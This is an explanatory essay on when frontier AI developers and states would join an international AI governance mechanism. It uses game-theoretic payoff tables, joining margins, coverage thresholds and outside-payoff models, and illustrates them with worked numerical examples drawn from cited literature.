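# When Frontier AI Developers Would Join an International Governance Mechanism: The Game Theory of Participation

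## What a developer decides when it joins or stays outside

An international mechanism for governing frontier AI is an arrangement, with rules, checks and sanctions, that AI developers or their governments can join or refuse. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day, and frontier developers are the few companies and state programmes that train them. One reason to govern these models internationally is that a model that helps someone make a weapon, or that its makers can no longer control, endangers people in countries that had no say in its training. Another is that a government that regulates alone may worry about falling behind its rivals, as Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, an early survey of bodies that might govern AI. Neither states nor companies have to join such a body, and the survey listed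 "incentivizing participation" first among the challenges for an organisation that would set safety standards and monitor compliance.

The duties of membership could be light or heavy. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, reviewed proposals made since 2023 and found that most would impose duties on developers whose models exceed a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetical operations used to train a model. The proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, and the European Union's AI Act already uses the top figure to identify general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The duties might include reporting large training runs, letting outsiders test a model for dangerous capabilities, and opening security and safety procedures to auditors. Scholefield and colleagues would also let a network of AI safety institutes (government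 bodies that test advanced models) pause development when the risk is unacceptable.

Some proposals go much further than reporting rules, which require a company to spend some staff time and give up some secrecy. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty under which a coalition of states would restrict frontier AI research itself. Companies could still serve their existing models to customers, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes, but they would have to stop working on better ones. Whether a developer would join an AI treaty therefore depends on what the treaty requires.

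### Joining and obeying

A developer can join and follow the rules, join and secretly break them, or stay outside. Even one that would follow the rules as a member may decline to join, so honest membership has to be better for it than both cheating and staying outside.

Game theorists compare courses of action by their payoffs. A payoff is a number that represents everything the player cares about in an outcome, including profit, security, standing, and the chance of a catastrophe. The outside payoff is what a developer gets if it does not join. The joining margin is the payoff of joining and following the rules minus the outside payoff. The following margin is the payoff of joining and following the rules minus the payoff of joining and cheating.

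It is easy to confuse the decision to join with the decision to comply, and doing so leads to bad designs. If a mechanism has no inspectors, joining demands little, so every developer joins and none changes what it does in its laboratories. If the mechanism has large fines and error-prone inspectors, the fines deter cheating, but they also deter joining, because an honest developer might be fined by mistake.

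Most technical work on AI agreements is about compliance. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define verification as processes or tools that give one party greater confidence that another is following the agreed rules, and they plan for states that might spend billions of dollars on evasion. Verification also affects the decision to join, though less directly, because a developer has more reason to accept limits if it can see that its rivals are keeping to theirs.

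A member that can leave an agreement is in effect deciding repeatedly whether to belong, so the right to withdraw is part of the decision to join. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines a cap on training compute signed by the NATO countries and China, with some weaker but not negligible states outside. Great powers in that position would comply mainly to protect their reputations. Finke expects them to want a way out, because their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly, and recommends four months' notice. The fastest build of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a signatory could leave in time to respond if an outsider started catching up. Such an exit clause makes signing less risky, but it also makes the other signatories' commitments somewhat less valuable.

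### Who the player is

A treaty binds states, while a code or pledge binds the companies that sign it. In the Global Digital Compact, which United Nations members adopted in 2024, states committed themselves to keeping their digital legislation in line with international human rights law. Chesterman (2026) observes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that they only "call[ed] on" technology companies to respect human rights. Chesterman argues more broadly that governments and private firms hold different kinds of power over frontier AI. Governments control markets, infrastructure and the supply of advanced chips, while firms decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards, and when to release it.

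When a state is the player, its payoff from staying outside depends on national concerns such as military position, economic growth and the fear of dependence on a rival. One state's signature can bring in every developer on its territory, so coverage grows in large jumps. The companies then don't decide whether to join, but they do decide whether to obey the domestic law that carries out the treaty, and they can lobby against ratification or look for a more permissive country. The state also has to be willing to police its own leading companies, and that willingness can lapse. Chesterman gives the example of the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration adopted in January 2025 and the next administration declined to enforce.

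When the players are companies, the payoff from staying outside is commercial: revenue, investors, the ability to hire, and a place in the race. Coverage rises one firm at a time. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that private governance has an advantage because private bodies work across borders more readily than governments do. This helps a mechanism get started, but it helps less when a rival declines to sign or a signatory changes its mind, because a voluntary code has no legal mandate. A company also cannot sign on behalf of a state programme.

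In practice, governments and companies overlap as players. A government can bring a company into the mechanism through legislation, licences or purchasing, and in a state programme the government is itself the developer. Gruetzemacher and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, ran games that simulated a race to build radically transformative AI. Some races were between companies and some between states, but in most games states raced through companies they funded or backed. The agreements that gave the best chance of a good ending provided for verifying the conduct of both states and companies.

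Someone judging a real mechanism should therefore compare the gains and losses from joining at least twice, once for the government that signs and once for the company subject to the agreement. Many models don't make this separation. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the policy research organisation RAND, assume that countries guide their firms' choices. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat each state as a single rational actor and list this as a limitation, since a president facing an election may not share the country's thirty-year goals.

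### Two games

The value of joining depends on what others do. The RAND model illustrates this with two countries that each choose a cautious or an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for people in most or all economic and military tasks. Exactly one country gets there first and takes the larger prize. If either accelerates, both incur a penalty that represents the added risk of catastrophe.

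In the participation version of this game, "join" means taking the cautious path under a mechanism, and "stay outside" means accelerating. To keep the table small, joining includes obeying the mechanism. The numbers are invented. Coming first is worth 10 and coming second is worth 2. Players moving at the same speed have an even chance of coming first, but a cautious player facing an accelerating one has a one-in-four chance. The shared cost is 1. Each cell lists A's payoff first.

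| | B joins | B stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins** | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| **A stays outside** | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

If B joins, A gets 7 outside and 6 inside. If B stays outside, A gets 5 outside and 3 inside. A's joining margin is −1 in the first case and −2 in the second, so A stays outside whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Each gets 5, though each would get 6 if both joined. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed at RAND in 1950. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only its own, and the only equilibrium here is for both to stay outside.

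Now raise the shared cost from 1 to 4 and leave everything else alone.

| | B joins | B stays outside |
|---|---|---|
| **A joins** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **A stays outside** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A's joining margin is now +2 if B joins and −2 if B does not. There are two equilibria: both players join or both stay out, and both prefer joining. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, a trust dilemma or a coordination game. The game changes type where the shared cost equals the extra prize a player can expect from accelerating against a cautious rival, which with these numbers is (½ − ¼) × (10 − 2) = 2.

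Greater danger lowers how confident A must be that B will join, but it doesn't remove the bad equilibrium. Once B has accelerated, A bears the shared loss whether or not it joins, and by joining alone it would only give up its chance of winning. In the second table, joining is the better choice for A if it thinks B is more than 50% likely to join. With a shared loss of 10, that threshold falls to 20%. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) base their case for an agreement on this relationship: the worse a race would be for everyone, the less reliable verification has to be.

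In a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance doesn't help. A player that is certain of the other's restraint still does better by staying out, so only a change in the payoffs, through penalties, rewards or restrictions on outsiders, will bring it in. In an assurance game, the payoffs may already be good enough, but the players lack confidence in one another. Inspections can supply that confidence, as can a rule that nobody is bound until enough have signed. A designer who cannot tell which game is being played can take the cautious option of designing for a prisoner's dilemma. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, note that any adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma will also solve a stag hunt, another name for an assurance game. However, this approach is expensive, and heavy penalties may frighten off honest members.

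People who study the AI race disagree about which payoff table fits it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, argues that defection dominates and that AI is harder to coordinate than nuclear weapons were, because civilian and military uses are inseparable, entry is cheap and verification is infeasible. Those obstacles would make any agreement harder to keep, but they do not by themselves show that a developer would do better by staying out if all the others joined.

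*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post, reduces the choice between building superintelligence and holding back to a ratio. Suppose that nothing happens if nobody builds it, and that a lone builder either wins W or, with probability p, causes a catastrophe and loses D. Building alone then beats mutual restraint only if (1 − p)W is greater than pD, which means p must be below W / (W + D). If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the prisoner's dilemma ends once the risk reaches 10%. If the two are equally large, it ends at 50%. The post applies the same reasoning to the United States and China and to Anthropic and OpenAI. The argument's weak point is that it depends on the decision-makers' own estimates of W, D and p. With a 10% threshold, a leader who puts the risk at 1% is still in a prisoner's dilemma, while one who puts it at 20% is not.

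Rivals are also seldom equal. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two states choose between pausing and racing towards superintelligence, and a state that wins by racing has a 15% risk of losing control. In their winner-takes-all case, with moderate uncertainty about the technology and a catastrophe as bad as a safe win is good, their formulas give an assurance game for evenly matched states. If one state has a lead that would win 73% of the time at equal speed, the leader pauses and the laggard races, whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues call this result, which matches neither of the two tables, "Subversion". A mechanism could therefore attract the strongest developer in the world and still fail to attract the second strongest.

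### Where the terms come from

The terms "joining margin" and "coverage threshold" come from "The AI Regulator's Dilemma", an August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum whose author reports no formal training in computer science or game theory. The post considers one developer making one decision, and its central idea is that membership is worth more when more of the frontier has joined. Effective coverage is the fraction of the frontier that has joined, excluding any capacity that members have signed up but nobody can credibly check. The coverage threshold is the level of effective coverage at which the joining margin is zero. It plays roughly the same role for a group of developers as the 50% does for A in the second table.

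Economists first asked the underlying question decades ago, about price-fixing. In *On the Stability of Collusive Price Leadership*, d'Aspremont, Jacquemin and colleagues (1983) studied a cartel that sets the price in a market where other firms remain outside it. They found that every firm gains from the cartel, but the firms outside it take a disproportionate share of the benefit. Even so, some stable cartel always exists when there is a finite number of identical firms.

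Environmental economists adopted the same test, under which a coalition is stable when no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join. *Model of an International Environmental Agreement among Asymmetric Nations* (2010) traces the term for the first condition, "internal stability", to the literature on markets with few sellers. Barrett (1994) explains in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that treaties need such a test because no third party can enforce them, so their members' interests have to hold them together. Finus's (2008) survey counts that paper among a handful from 1989 to 1994 that started the field. Frontier AI is similar in the way that matters most here, because an outsider may profit from members' restraint, which economists call free-riding.

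The designer of a particular mechanism first computes the joining margin at a given level of coverage, then replaces the simplest model's value of zero for staying outside with a realistic one. The next step is to check how the values of membership and of staying outside change as coverage grows. If the outside payoff rises faster, each new member weakens the next developer's reason to join. The designer then measures coverage, counting only signatures backed by credible verification, and sets penalties high enough to deter cheating but low enough for honest developers to accept. If the margin is still negative, rewards for members or restrictions on outsiders may raise it. Finally, the designer has to bring in enough developers, because a mechanism that benefits its members only once it covers half the frontier still starts with no coverage.

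## Calculating the joining margin and the coverage threshold

A developer that joins a mechanism and keeps its rules gains the value of membership, V. In exchange it bears the cost of following the rules, C, and runs a risk that inspectors will punish it by mistake. Let F be the loss that a sanction causes, such as a fine or the loss of a licence, and pₕ the probability that an honest member suffers one. The basic model, from the forum post that introduced the joining margin, adds these up:

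payoff of honest membership = V − C − pₕF

V, C and F must be on one scale, such as billions of euros in present value, and all the inputs must cover the same period. Using a 6% yearly chance of a false sanction with ten years of costs and benefits would be a serious mistake, because the chance of at least one false sanction over ten years is about 46%.

### What belongs in each term

C includes the salaries of a compliance team, the revenue lost when a safety test delays a release, and the member's share of the bill for inspections. The inspection bill can be large. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in frontier development between two rival countries that each pay for monitoring up front. In its main example, pausing together is worth 1.5 more to each country than racing, before monitoring costs. The monitoring needed to deter cheating at the start of the pause costs each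 country about 0.86, more than half of that gain.

Another cost of joining is leaking information to rivals. In *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate*, Ni, Zheng and Birge (2026) study banks that could catch more money laundering by pooling what they learn from their own transactions. They subtract two costs from a bank's benefit, one for compliance and one for information that leaks to competitors. An AI developer that opens its training and security procedures to outside auditors faces a similar leak, and C is the natural place to count it.

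The term pₕF is the expected loss from false sanctions. Legal scholars and economists know its deterrent effect from liability law. The leading example in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2013) is a company deciding whether to build a nuclear power plant. If the design is safe, extra precautions would waste money. But after an accident, a court may wrongly judge that the design was unsafe and hold the company liable for skipping those precautions. Some companies with safe designs therefore never build. In an AI mechanism too, the deterrent grows with both the error rate and the size of the penalty.

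V is the hardest term to pin down, because it depends on who else has joined. The basic model splits it into two parts:

V = V₀ + ΔV · c

Here c is effective coverage, which counts only verified capacity and runs from 0 to 1. V₀ is the value of membership at zero coverage, which might include security advice or a better reputation with customers. ΔV is the additional value at full coverage, which would include the benefit of knowing that rivals are under the same limits.

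A cost can also depend on coverage. Suppose that following the rules makes a member lose ground to outsiders, and that this loss falls linearly from k when everyone else is outside to zero when everyone has joined. The loss is then k(1 − c). Subtracting k from V₀ and adding k to ΔV accounts for it without a new term. C should then exclude this loss to avoid counting it twice.

### From the margin to the threshold

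The basic model sets the outside payoff to zero, so the joining margin equals the payoff of honest membership:

joining margin = V₀ + ΔV · c − C − pₕF

Setting this margin to zero and solving for c gives the coverage threshold, c*:

c* = (C + pₕF − V₀) / ΔV

The numerator is the part of a member's burden that the base value does not repay. The denominator is the rate at which coverage repays the rest. Higher compliance costs, larger sanctions and more frequent errors all raise the threshold, while a higher base value lowers it. A larger ΔV brings a positive threshold down, since each additional bit of coverage then does more for a member. (The formula assumes that ΔV is positive. If membership lost value as others joined, developers would want coverage *below* c*.)

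The numerical example uses V₀ = 0, so membership has no value until someone else is covered. The other values are ΔV = 0.80, coverage = 0.60, C = 0.20, F = 1.46 and pₕ = 0.06. This value of F makes the joining margin equal to the following margin, which is the advantage of obeying over secretly cheating.

Membership is then worth 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. Following the rules reduces this by 0.20, and false sanctions reduce it by 0.06 × 1.46 = 0.0876 on average. The joining margin is 0.48 − 0.20 − 0.0876 ≈ 0.192, which is positive, so the developer joins.

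The coverage threshold is (0.20 + 0.0876 − 0) / 0.80 = 0.3595, or about 0.360. Compliance contributes 0.25 and false sanctions contribute the remaining 0.11, so covering a quarter of the frontier would be enough if inspectors made no mistakes.

These values are illustrative, not estimates from a real developer's accounts, and 0.360 is not a forecast of how much of the frontier a real mechanism needs to cover. More elaborate models have the same weakness. Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the figures for what survival and strategic control are worth to each country, and treats the other national values as illustrative. The threshold depends only on the ratios between V₀, ΔV, C and F, so multiplying all four by ten leaves c* at 0.360. An analyst who cannot put a price on membership may therefore still be able to judge whether obeying the rules costs a quarter or three quarters of what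 full coverage would be worth.

### Which inputs matter most

The next table changes one input at a time by 50% and leaves the others at their starting values.

| Input (starting value) | Margin, input 50% lower | Margin, input 50% higher | c*, input 50% lower | c*, input 50% higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage c (0.60) | −0.048 | 0.432 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Coverage-dependent value ΔV (0.80) | −0.048 | 0.432 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
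| Compliance cost C (0.20) | 0.292 | 0.092 | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| Sanction loss F (1.46) | 0.236 | 0.149 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| False-sanction chance pₕ (0.06) | 0.236 | 0.149 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

Of the changes, only halving coverage and halving ΔV make the developer stay out. Both give a margin of −0.048 because the model multiplies coverage by ΔV, but the remedies differ. When coverage falls to 0.30, the threshold is still 0.36, so a few more verified members would make joining worthwhile again. Halving ΔV leaves coverage at 0.60 but doubles the threshold to 0.72. Recruiting more members would still work, but a designer might do better to find out why membership is worth so little.

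The choice of a 50% change affects which inputs eliminate the margin. A 40% fall in either coverage or ΔV is enough. Compliance costs (C) would have to rise by 96%, so a 50% increase leaves the margin positive, but doubling them would make it −0.008. The chance of a false sanction could more than triple, to 19%, before an honest developer would no longer gain from joining. The table omits V₀ because a 50% change has no effect on a baseline of zero, but each 0.10 increase in V₀ adds 0.10 to the margin and lowers the threshold by 0.125.

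Changing inputs one at a time also doesn't show what happens when several change together. If coverage is a quarter lower than expected, at 0.45, the margin is still 0.072. If compliance costs 50% more than expected, the margin is still 0.092. If both happen, the margin is −0.028. Small shortfalls like these seem more likely than a single input being far worse than expected, and some may occur together, since a mechanism with expensive rules may also attract fewer members.

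### Thresholds above one and below zero

Coverage can't exceed 1, but the formula for c* can give a value above 1. Suppose the mechanism requires a developer to stop work on better models and this raises C from 0.20 to 0.90. The threshold becomes 0.9876 / 0.80, or about 1.23. Even if every other frontier developer joined and submitted to inspection, the margin would be −0.188. Recruiting members is then pointless until the designer lowers the burden or makes membership more valuable.

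At the other extreme, c* is below zero when the base value alone exceeds the burden. If V₀ were 0.35 in the numerical example, c* would be about −0.08. A developer would then gain 0.062 from joining even if the mechanism covered nobody else, so the mechanism would have no start-up problem.

One developer's plan contains duties that seem to fall on both sides of zero. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes three steps for slowing the growth of AI capabilities. The first gives outside evaluators continuing access to a company, much like employees have, so that they can check its safety practices. Anthropic, which Amodei heads, committed to this step unilaterally. The second step, common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, needs coordination among companies in democratic countries, and the third needs coordination among governments worldwide.

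Anthropic's commitment does not establish that the first step has a negative threshold and the others have positive ones. Amodei also called on governments to require other frontier companies to match the commitment, so part of what Anthropic hoped to gain may depend on coverage. A company can rationally go first at a loss if it expects that doing so will lead others to follow, but the basic model does not include that motive.

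### When value does not grow in a straight line

The formula V₀ + ΔV · c assumes that each additional tenth of the frontier adds the same amount to the value of membership. In *A Theory of the Critical Mass*, Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985) consider such straight-line relationships uncommon in collective action. They compare several "production functions", which relate what people contribute to what the group gets, and illustrate two with telephone calls about a pothole. In a middle-class area, the first call gives a 40% chance of a repair, the second raises it to 70%, and the sixth raises it only from 88% to 90%. In a poor area with little political influence, the first 20 calls bring the chance to 1% and the next 20 to 10%, but another 20 worry city hall officials and bring it to 90%.

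A mechanism whose main benefit is shared information may resemble the middle-class street. Ni and colleagues assume that each new bank adds to every member's ability to detect money laundering, but by less than the one before. Replacing 0.80c with 0.80√c in the numerical example lowers the threshold from 0.36 to 0.13, because 0.80√c has the same values at zero and full coverage but rises fastest at the start. A club for exchanging reports of AI safety incidents might therefore attract members early, if members learned the most from the first few reports.

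A pause looks more like the poor street. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, describes every company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down on its own. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a report on how AI speeds up AI research, declined to call for an immediate pause by a single laboratory. Quartz (2026) reported Anthropic's argument that a credible slowdown would require several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify one another. A pause by one company "would change who the front-runner is" (quoted in Lawfare), and letting the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. If that is right, the first members of a pause add almost nothing, and V₀ may be negative.

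Value may also level off at the top. The sociologist Anthony Oberschall, whom *The dynamics of production functions* (2010) quotes, expected a demonstration to have little impact while it was small and to gain little more once it was very large. Putting the slow start and the levelling-off together gives an S-shaped curve. One simple version is:

V = ΔV · c³ / (c³ + (1 − c)³)

Like the straight line, this curve starts at zero and reaches half of ΔV at a coverage of 0.50 and all of ΔV at full coverage. At the threshold, the benefit of membership equals its burden of 0.2876, which is 0.3595 of ΔV. The fraction in the formula must therefore equal 0.3595, so c³/(1 − c)³ = 0.3595/0.6405 = 0.561. Taking the cube root gives c/(1 − c) = 0.825, so c* = 0.825/1.825 = 0.45.

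| Coverage | V, straight line | Margin, straight line | V, S-shaped | Margin, S-shaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.080 | −0.208 | 0.001 | −0.287 |
| 0.30 | 0.240 | −0.048 | 0.058 | −0.229 |
| 0.40 | 0.320 | 0.032 | 0.183 | −0.105 |
| 0.50 | 0.400 | 0.112 | 0.400 | 0.112 |
| 0.60 | 0.480 | 0.192 | 0.617 | 0.330 |
| 0.90 | 0.720 | 0.432 | 0.799 | 0.511 |

The coverage threshold rises from 0.36 on the straight line to 0.45 on the S-shaped curve. A designer who assumed a straight line would expect developers to join at coverage levels between those two, but they would refuse. The mistake is more serious at lower coverage. At 0.30, the developer is only 0.048 short of joining on the straight line, so a small subsidy might seem to be enough, but the shortfall on the S-shaped curve is almost five times as large.

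The S shape can also lower the threshold. If C were 0.40, the straight line would put c* at 0.61 and the curve would put it at 0.54, because the curve is above the line once coverage passes one half. The position of the steep part of the curve matters more. Suppose that membership reaches half its full value only at a coverage of 0.70, perhaps because a single large outsider could undo everyone else's restraint. Multiplying (1 − c)³ in the formula by 12.7 produces this shift. With the developer's original costs and value at full coverage, the threshold rises to 0.66, and the margin at the starting coverage of 0.60 is −0.120, so the developer now stays out.

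None of these works measures the curve for frontier AI, and the older literature on treaties gives a reason to take that gap seriously. *Participation Games and international environmental agreements* (Karp and Simon, 2012) shows that the widespread, decades-old view that such agreements stay small when there is much to gain from cooperating rests partly on an assumption about the shape of a cost curve. The paper's central tool, the "joiner's gain", is a country's payoff as the newest member minus its payoff if it had stayed out, which is close to the joining margin. Karp and Simon prove that a stable agreement never has more than three members if benefits rise in a straight line with total pollution cuts and the cost of each further cut rises at a steady or increasing rate. If further cuts still become more expensive but there is no restriction on how fast their cost rises, a stable agreement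 can be of any size.

### Uncertain coverage

Developers usually have to decide before they know how many others will join. When the margin is linear in coverage, they can calculate the expected margin from the expected coverage alone. If coverage is sure to be 0.60, the margin is 0.192. If it is equally likely to be 0.30 or 0.90, the margin is either −0.048 or 0.432, which also averages 0.192.

On the S-shaped curve centred on one half, the same gamble has an average margin of 0.141, compared with 0.330 for a guaranteed 0.60. Uncertainty makes joining less attractive here because a member loses much more from a fall to 0.30 than it gains from a rise to 0.90.

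The effect reverses at low coverage. If a developer is sure that coverage will be 0.30, its margin is −0.229 and it stays out. If it thinks coverage is equally likely to be 0 or 0.60, the expected coverage is still 0.30, but the average margin is +0.021 and it joins. A new mechanism with a real chance of growing may attract more developers than one that everybody expects to remain small. Announcing a single best estimate of coverage would hide that difference, so a designer should calculate the margin for each plausible level and average the margins.

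### What the basic model leaves out

This averaging assumes that the developer is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about expected payoffs. In the numerical example, an honest member has a 94% chance of gaining 0.28 and a 6% chance of ending up with 0.28 − 1.46 = −1.18. A start-up that could not survive the loss would not treat this gamble as equivalent to its average, a gain of 0.192. A more cautious developer would still join if it weighed a net loss three times as heavily as a gain of the same size, but not if it weighed the loss four times as heavily.

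The model also treats coverage as fixed, although a developer changes it by joining. A large developer should therefore calculate its margin using coverage that includes its own capacity. Suppose the members cover 0.30 of the frontier and a developer with a further 0.10 is considering whether to join. At a coverage of 0.30, the straight-line margin is −0.048. Once the developer joins and inspectors can verify its capacity, coverage is 0.40 and the margin is +0.032.

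The model has only one decision, so nobody can leave later, and its values never change. In practice, some of these values are bound to affect one another. More frequent inspections, for example, might raise effective coverage but also add to C. The values can also change with time alone. In Gan's example, the two countries remain in the pause, so coverage stays the same, but computing power keeps growing. A country that secretly resumed development would therefore catch up sooner, and deterring it would take more monitoring. The cost to each country rises from 0.86 at the start to about 1.80 after two years.

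Setting the payoff for staying outside to zero is the most consequential simplification. It is harmless if V and C measure changes from the developer's position outside, because the zero then only fixes the scale. Schwartzstein and Shleifer can use zero without this adjustment because a company that decides against building a power plant earns nothing from it. But a developer that declines to join an AI mechanism continues to train and sell models, and may also benefit from the members' restraint.

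In Gan's figures, cooperation after two years of the pause is still worth 0.70 to each country, net of monitoring costs. Racing is worth 1.0, so both countries would refuse to take part. Setting the outside payoff at zero would wrongly suggest that they have good reason to take part.

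## Valuing the choice to stay outside

With a realistic outside payoff, O₀, in place of zero, the joining margin is:

joining margin = V₀ + ΔV · c − C − pₕF − O₀

The coverage threshold becomes:

c* = (C + pₕF + O₀ − V₀) / ΔV

*The AI Regulator's Dilemma* sets O₀ to zero. With that value, the margin in the numerical example was 0.192 at a coverage of 0.60, and the threshold was 0.360. If O₀ is 0.30, the margin at the same coverage falls to −0.108 and the developer stays out. The threshold rises to 0.5876 / 0.80, or about 0.735, so the mechanism has to cover about twice as much of the frontier before the developer benefits from joining, even though the mechanism itself is unchanged.

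At full coverage, membership is worth 0.80 and its burden is 0.2876, which leaves 0.512. A developer whose outside payoff is higher than that stays out at any level of coverage. At a coverage of 0.60, the limit is 0.192, the same as the old joining margin. A margin calculated with a zero outside payoff is therefore still useful, because the designer can read it as the highest outside payoff a developer can have and still join.

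### What the outside payoff contains

A simple formula for O₀ has five inputs:

O₀ = (1 − p)(w · Π + R) − p · L

Here w is the chance that the developer wins the race from outside, Π is the prize for winning, and R is the value of locations and customers available only to an outsider. Staying outside raises the chance of a catastrophe by p, and L is what the developer itself would lose in one. With w = 0.40, Π = 1, R = 0.10, p = 0.10 and L = 1.5, the outside payoff is 0.90 × 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.30. These values are illustrative, like the others in the example.

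In the catastrophe term, p covers only the risk added by staying outside, because a disaster that a rival would have caused anyway hits the developer whether or not it joins. L counts only the developer's own loss, not the harm to the world. A company's shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth, however many other people die, whereas a government has a whole population to lose. The same race can therefore look worthwhile to a company but reckless to its government.

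A developer that stays out avoids compliance costs, but the joining margin already includes this advantage because C reduces the payoff of membership. Adding it to O₀ would count it twice. If national laws resembling the mechanism's rules bind outsiders too, C should include only the extra cost of belonging.

R depends on whether a developer can escape the rules by moving. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold's *AI regulation* describes a game in which a government regulates and a technology company complies, withdraws from the market, or evades. Evasion, also called regulatory arbitrage, means moving an activity to a country with lighter rules while still supplying customers in the first country. Google did this with Google Books by scanning the books in the United States, where copyright law has a fair-use defence, while still letting European readers use the service.

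Evasion is easier for digital services than for goods that officials can stop at a port. A frontier developer falls in between because it can serve a model across a border but trains it in a large data centre that a government can seize. Some countries may also compete to host the developer. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Ireland, which attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation while other EU countries bore part of the cost.

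Even so, Lancieri and colleagues consider evasion fairly rare, partly because companies expect governments to extend their rules abroad. After a court ruled that Microsoft did not have to give the FBI the emails it stored in Europe, Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, which covers data that American companies hold anywhere. If members apply an AI mechanism's rules to every model sold in their markets, a developer gains little by moving its laboratory. R can even be negative if staying outside means losing customers in member countries.

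### Leaders and followers

Developers in the same race have different values of w, and so different thresholds. If w, the chance of winning from outside, is 60% for a leader and 20% for a follower, and the other inputs stay the same, then O₀ is 0.48 for the leader and 0.12 for the follower. Their thresholds are 0.96 and 0.51. At a coverage of 0.60, the follower gains 0.072 by joining and the leader loses 0.288. If the leader owns more than 4% of the frontier, coverage without it stays below its threshold even if every other developer joins.

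Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine the same problem for two rival powers. Their subject is a proposed processor that would sit alongside an AI chip and prove how its owner was using it, and their appendix asks when an agreement built on such devices would be stable. They give cooperation a value of 1 for each side. Winning an unrestricted race is worth U(W), while losing it is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe. If P(doom) is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe and P(win) is the chance that a side wins it otherwise, that side's expected payoff from racing is:

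U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(win)

A side prefers the agreement when this is below 1. Aarne and Petrie suggest 1.5 for U(W) and 10% for P(doom), so a side would need at least a 74% chance of winning to prefer racing. Their inequality implies that even certain victory would not be worth it if P(doom) were above 1 − 1/U(W), or one-third in this example, although the paper prints this threshold as 1/U(W).

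For a treaty already in force, P(win) is the chance of winning for whoever cheats first. For a side deciding whether to enter, it reflects any lead that side already has. Aarne and Petrie conclude that entering may still benefit a side with an 80% chance of winning, given plausible values. But with their own example values, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 to the leader, compared with 1 for entering, so the leader would stay out. It would enter only if P(doom) were above about 17%, or if winning were worth less than 1.39.

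The follower has a 20% chance of winning and expects only 0.27 from racing, so it gains 0.73 from the agreement. It can therefore offer the leader concessions worth 0.08, such as a larger share of the permitted computing power. More generally, the two racing payoffs add up to U(W) × (1 − P(doom)), or 1.35 here, while the agreement is worth 2 in total. As long as the racing total is smaller and the two sides can transfer value, some division makes both better off. Making the follower's promise credible is harder, because the leader gives up its advantage at the start and has to trust the follower to keep providing the concessions.

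These figures treat defeat by a rival as being as bad as extinction, which Aarne and Petrie acknowledge is unrealistic. If defeat were worth 0.5, racing would be worth 1.17 to the leader and 0.63 to the follower, so the leader would demand more and the follower would have less to offer.

In the moratorium model by Roussel and colleagues, the laggard is more reluctant to pause than the leader. In their winner-takes-all case, a leader with a 73% chance of winning pauses however small the harm from a catastrophe, provided the laggard pauses too. The laggard pauses only if a catastrophe is at least 1.57 times as bad as a safe win is good. For two evenly matched states, the threshold is 0.76.

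The two models differ in whether the leader keeps its lead. Aarne and Petrie assume an equal agreement, so a leader that joins exchanges its 80% chance for the same payoff as everyone else. In the moratorium model, states that pause still compete, but more safely, and the leader remains the favourite. A real leader's decision to join therefore depends partly on whether the rules preserve its lead. A freeze on all frontier training roughly preserves it. A cap on training at the leader's present level lets the followers catch up, so it should attract them and deter the leader.

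States have a stronger self-interest in a moratorium when winning matters less. If the loser of a safe race keeps 30% of the winner's payoff instead of nothing, the laggard's figure falls from 1.57 to 0.80. The laggard would then pause alongside the leader even if a catastrophe were only as bad as a win is good. Greater confidence about the technology weakens the incentive to pause. Halving the model's uncertainty parameter raises the figure for evenly matched states from 0.76 to 1.59, because a state that cuts corners on safety can be surer of winning.

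Finke puts the United States about seven months ahead of China and expects the gap at the time of entry to strongly influence what signatories want. If the leader cares mainly about AI's risks, a larger gap gives it more freedom to insist that restrictions end only when the danger has really fallen. With a smaller gap, signatories would put more weight on conditions that are easy to verify and have worked in earlier treaties.

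### Why one developer's restraint achieves so little

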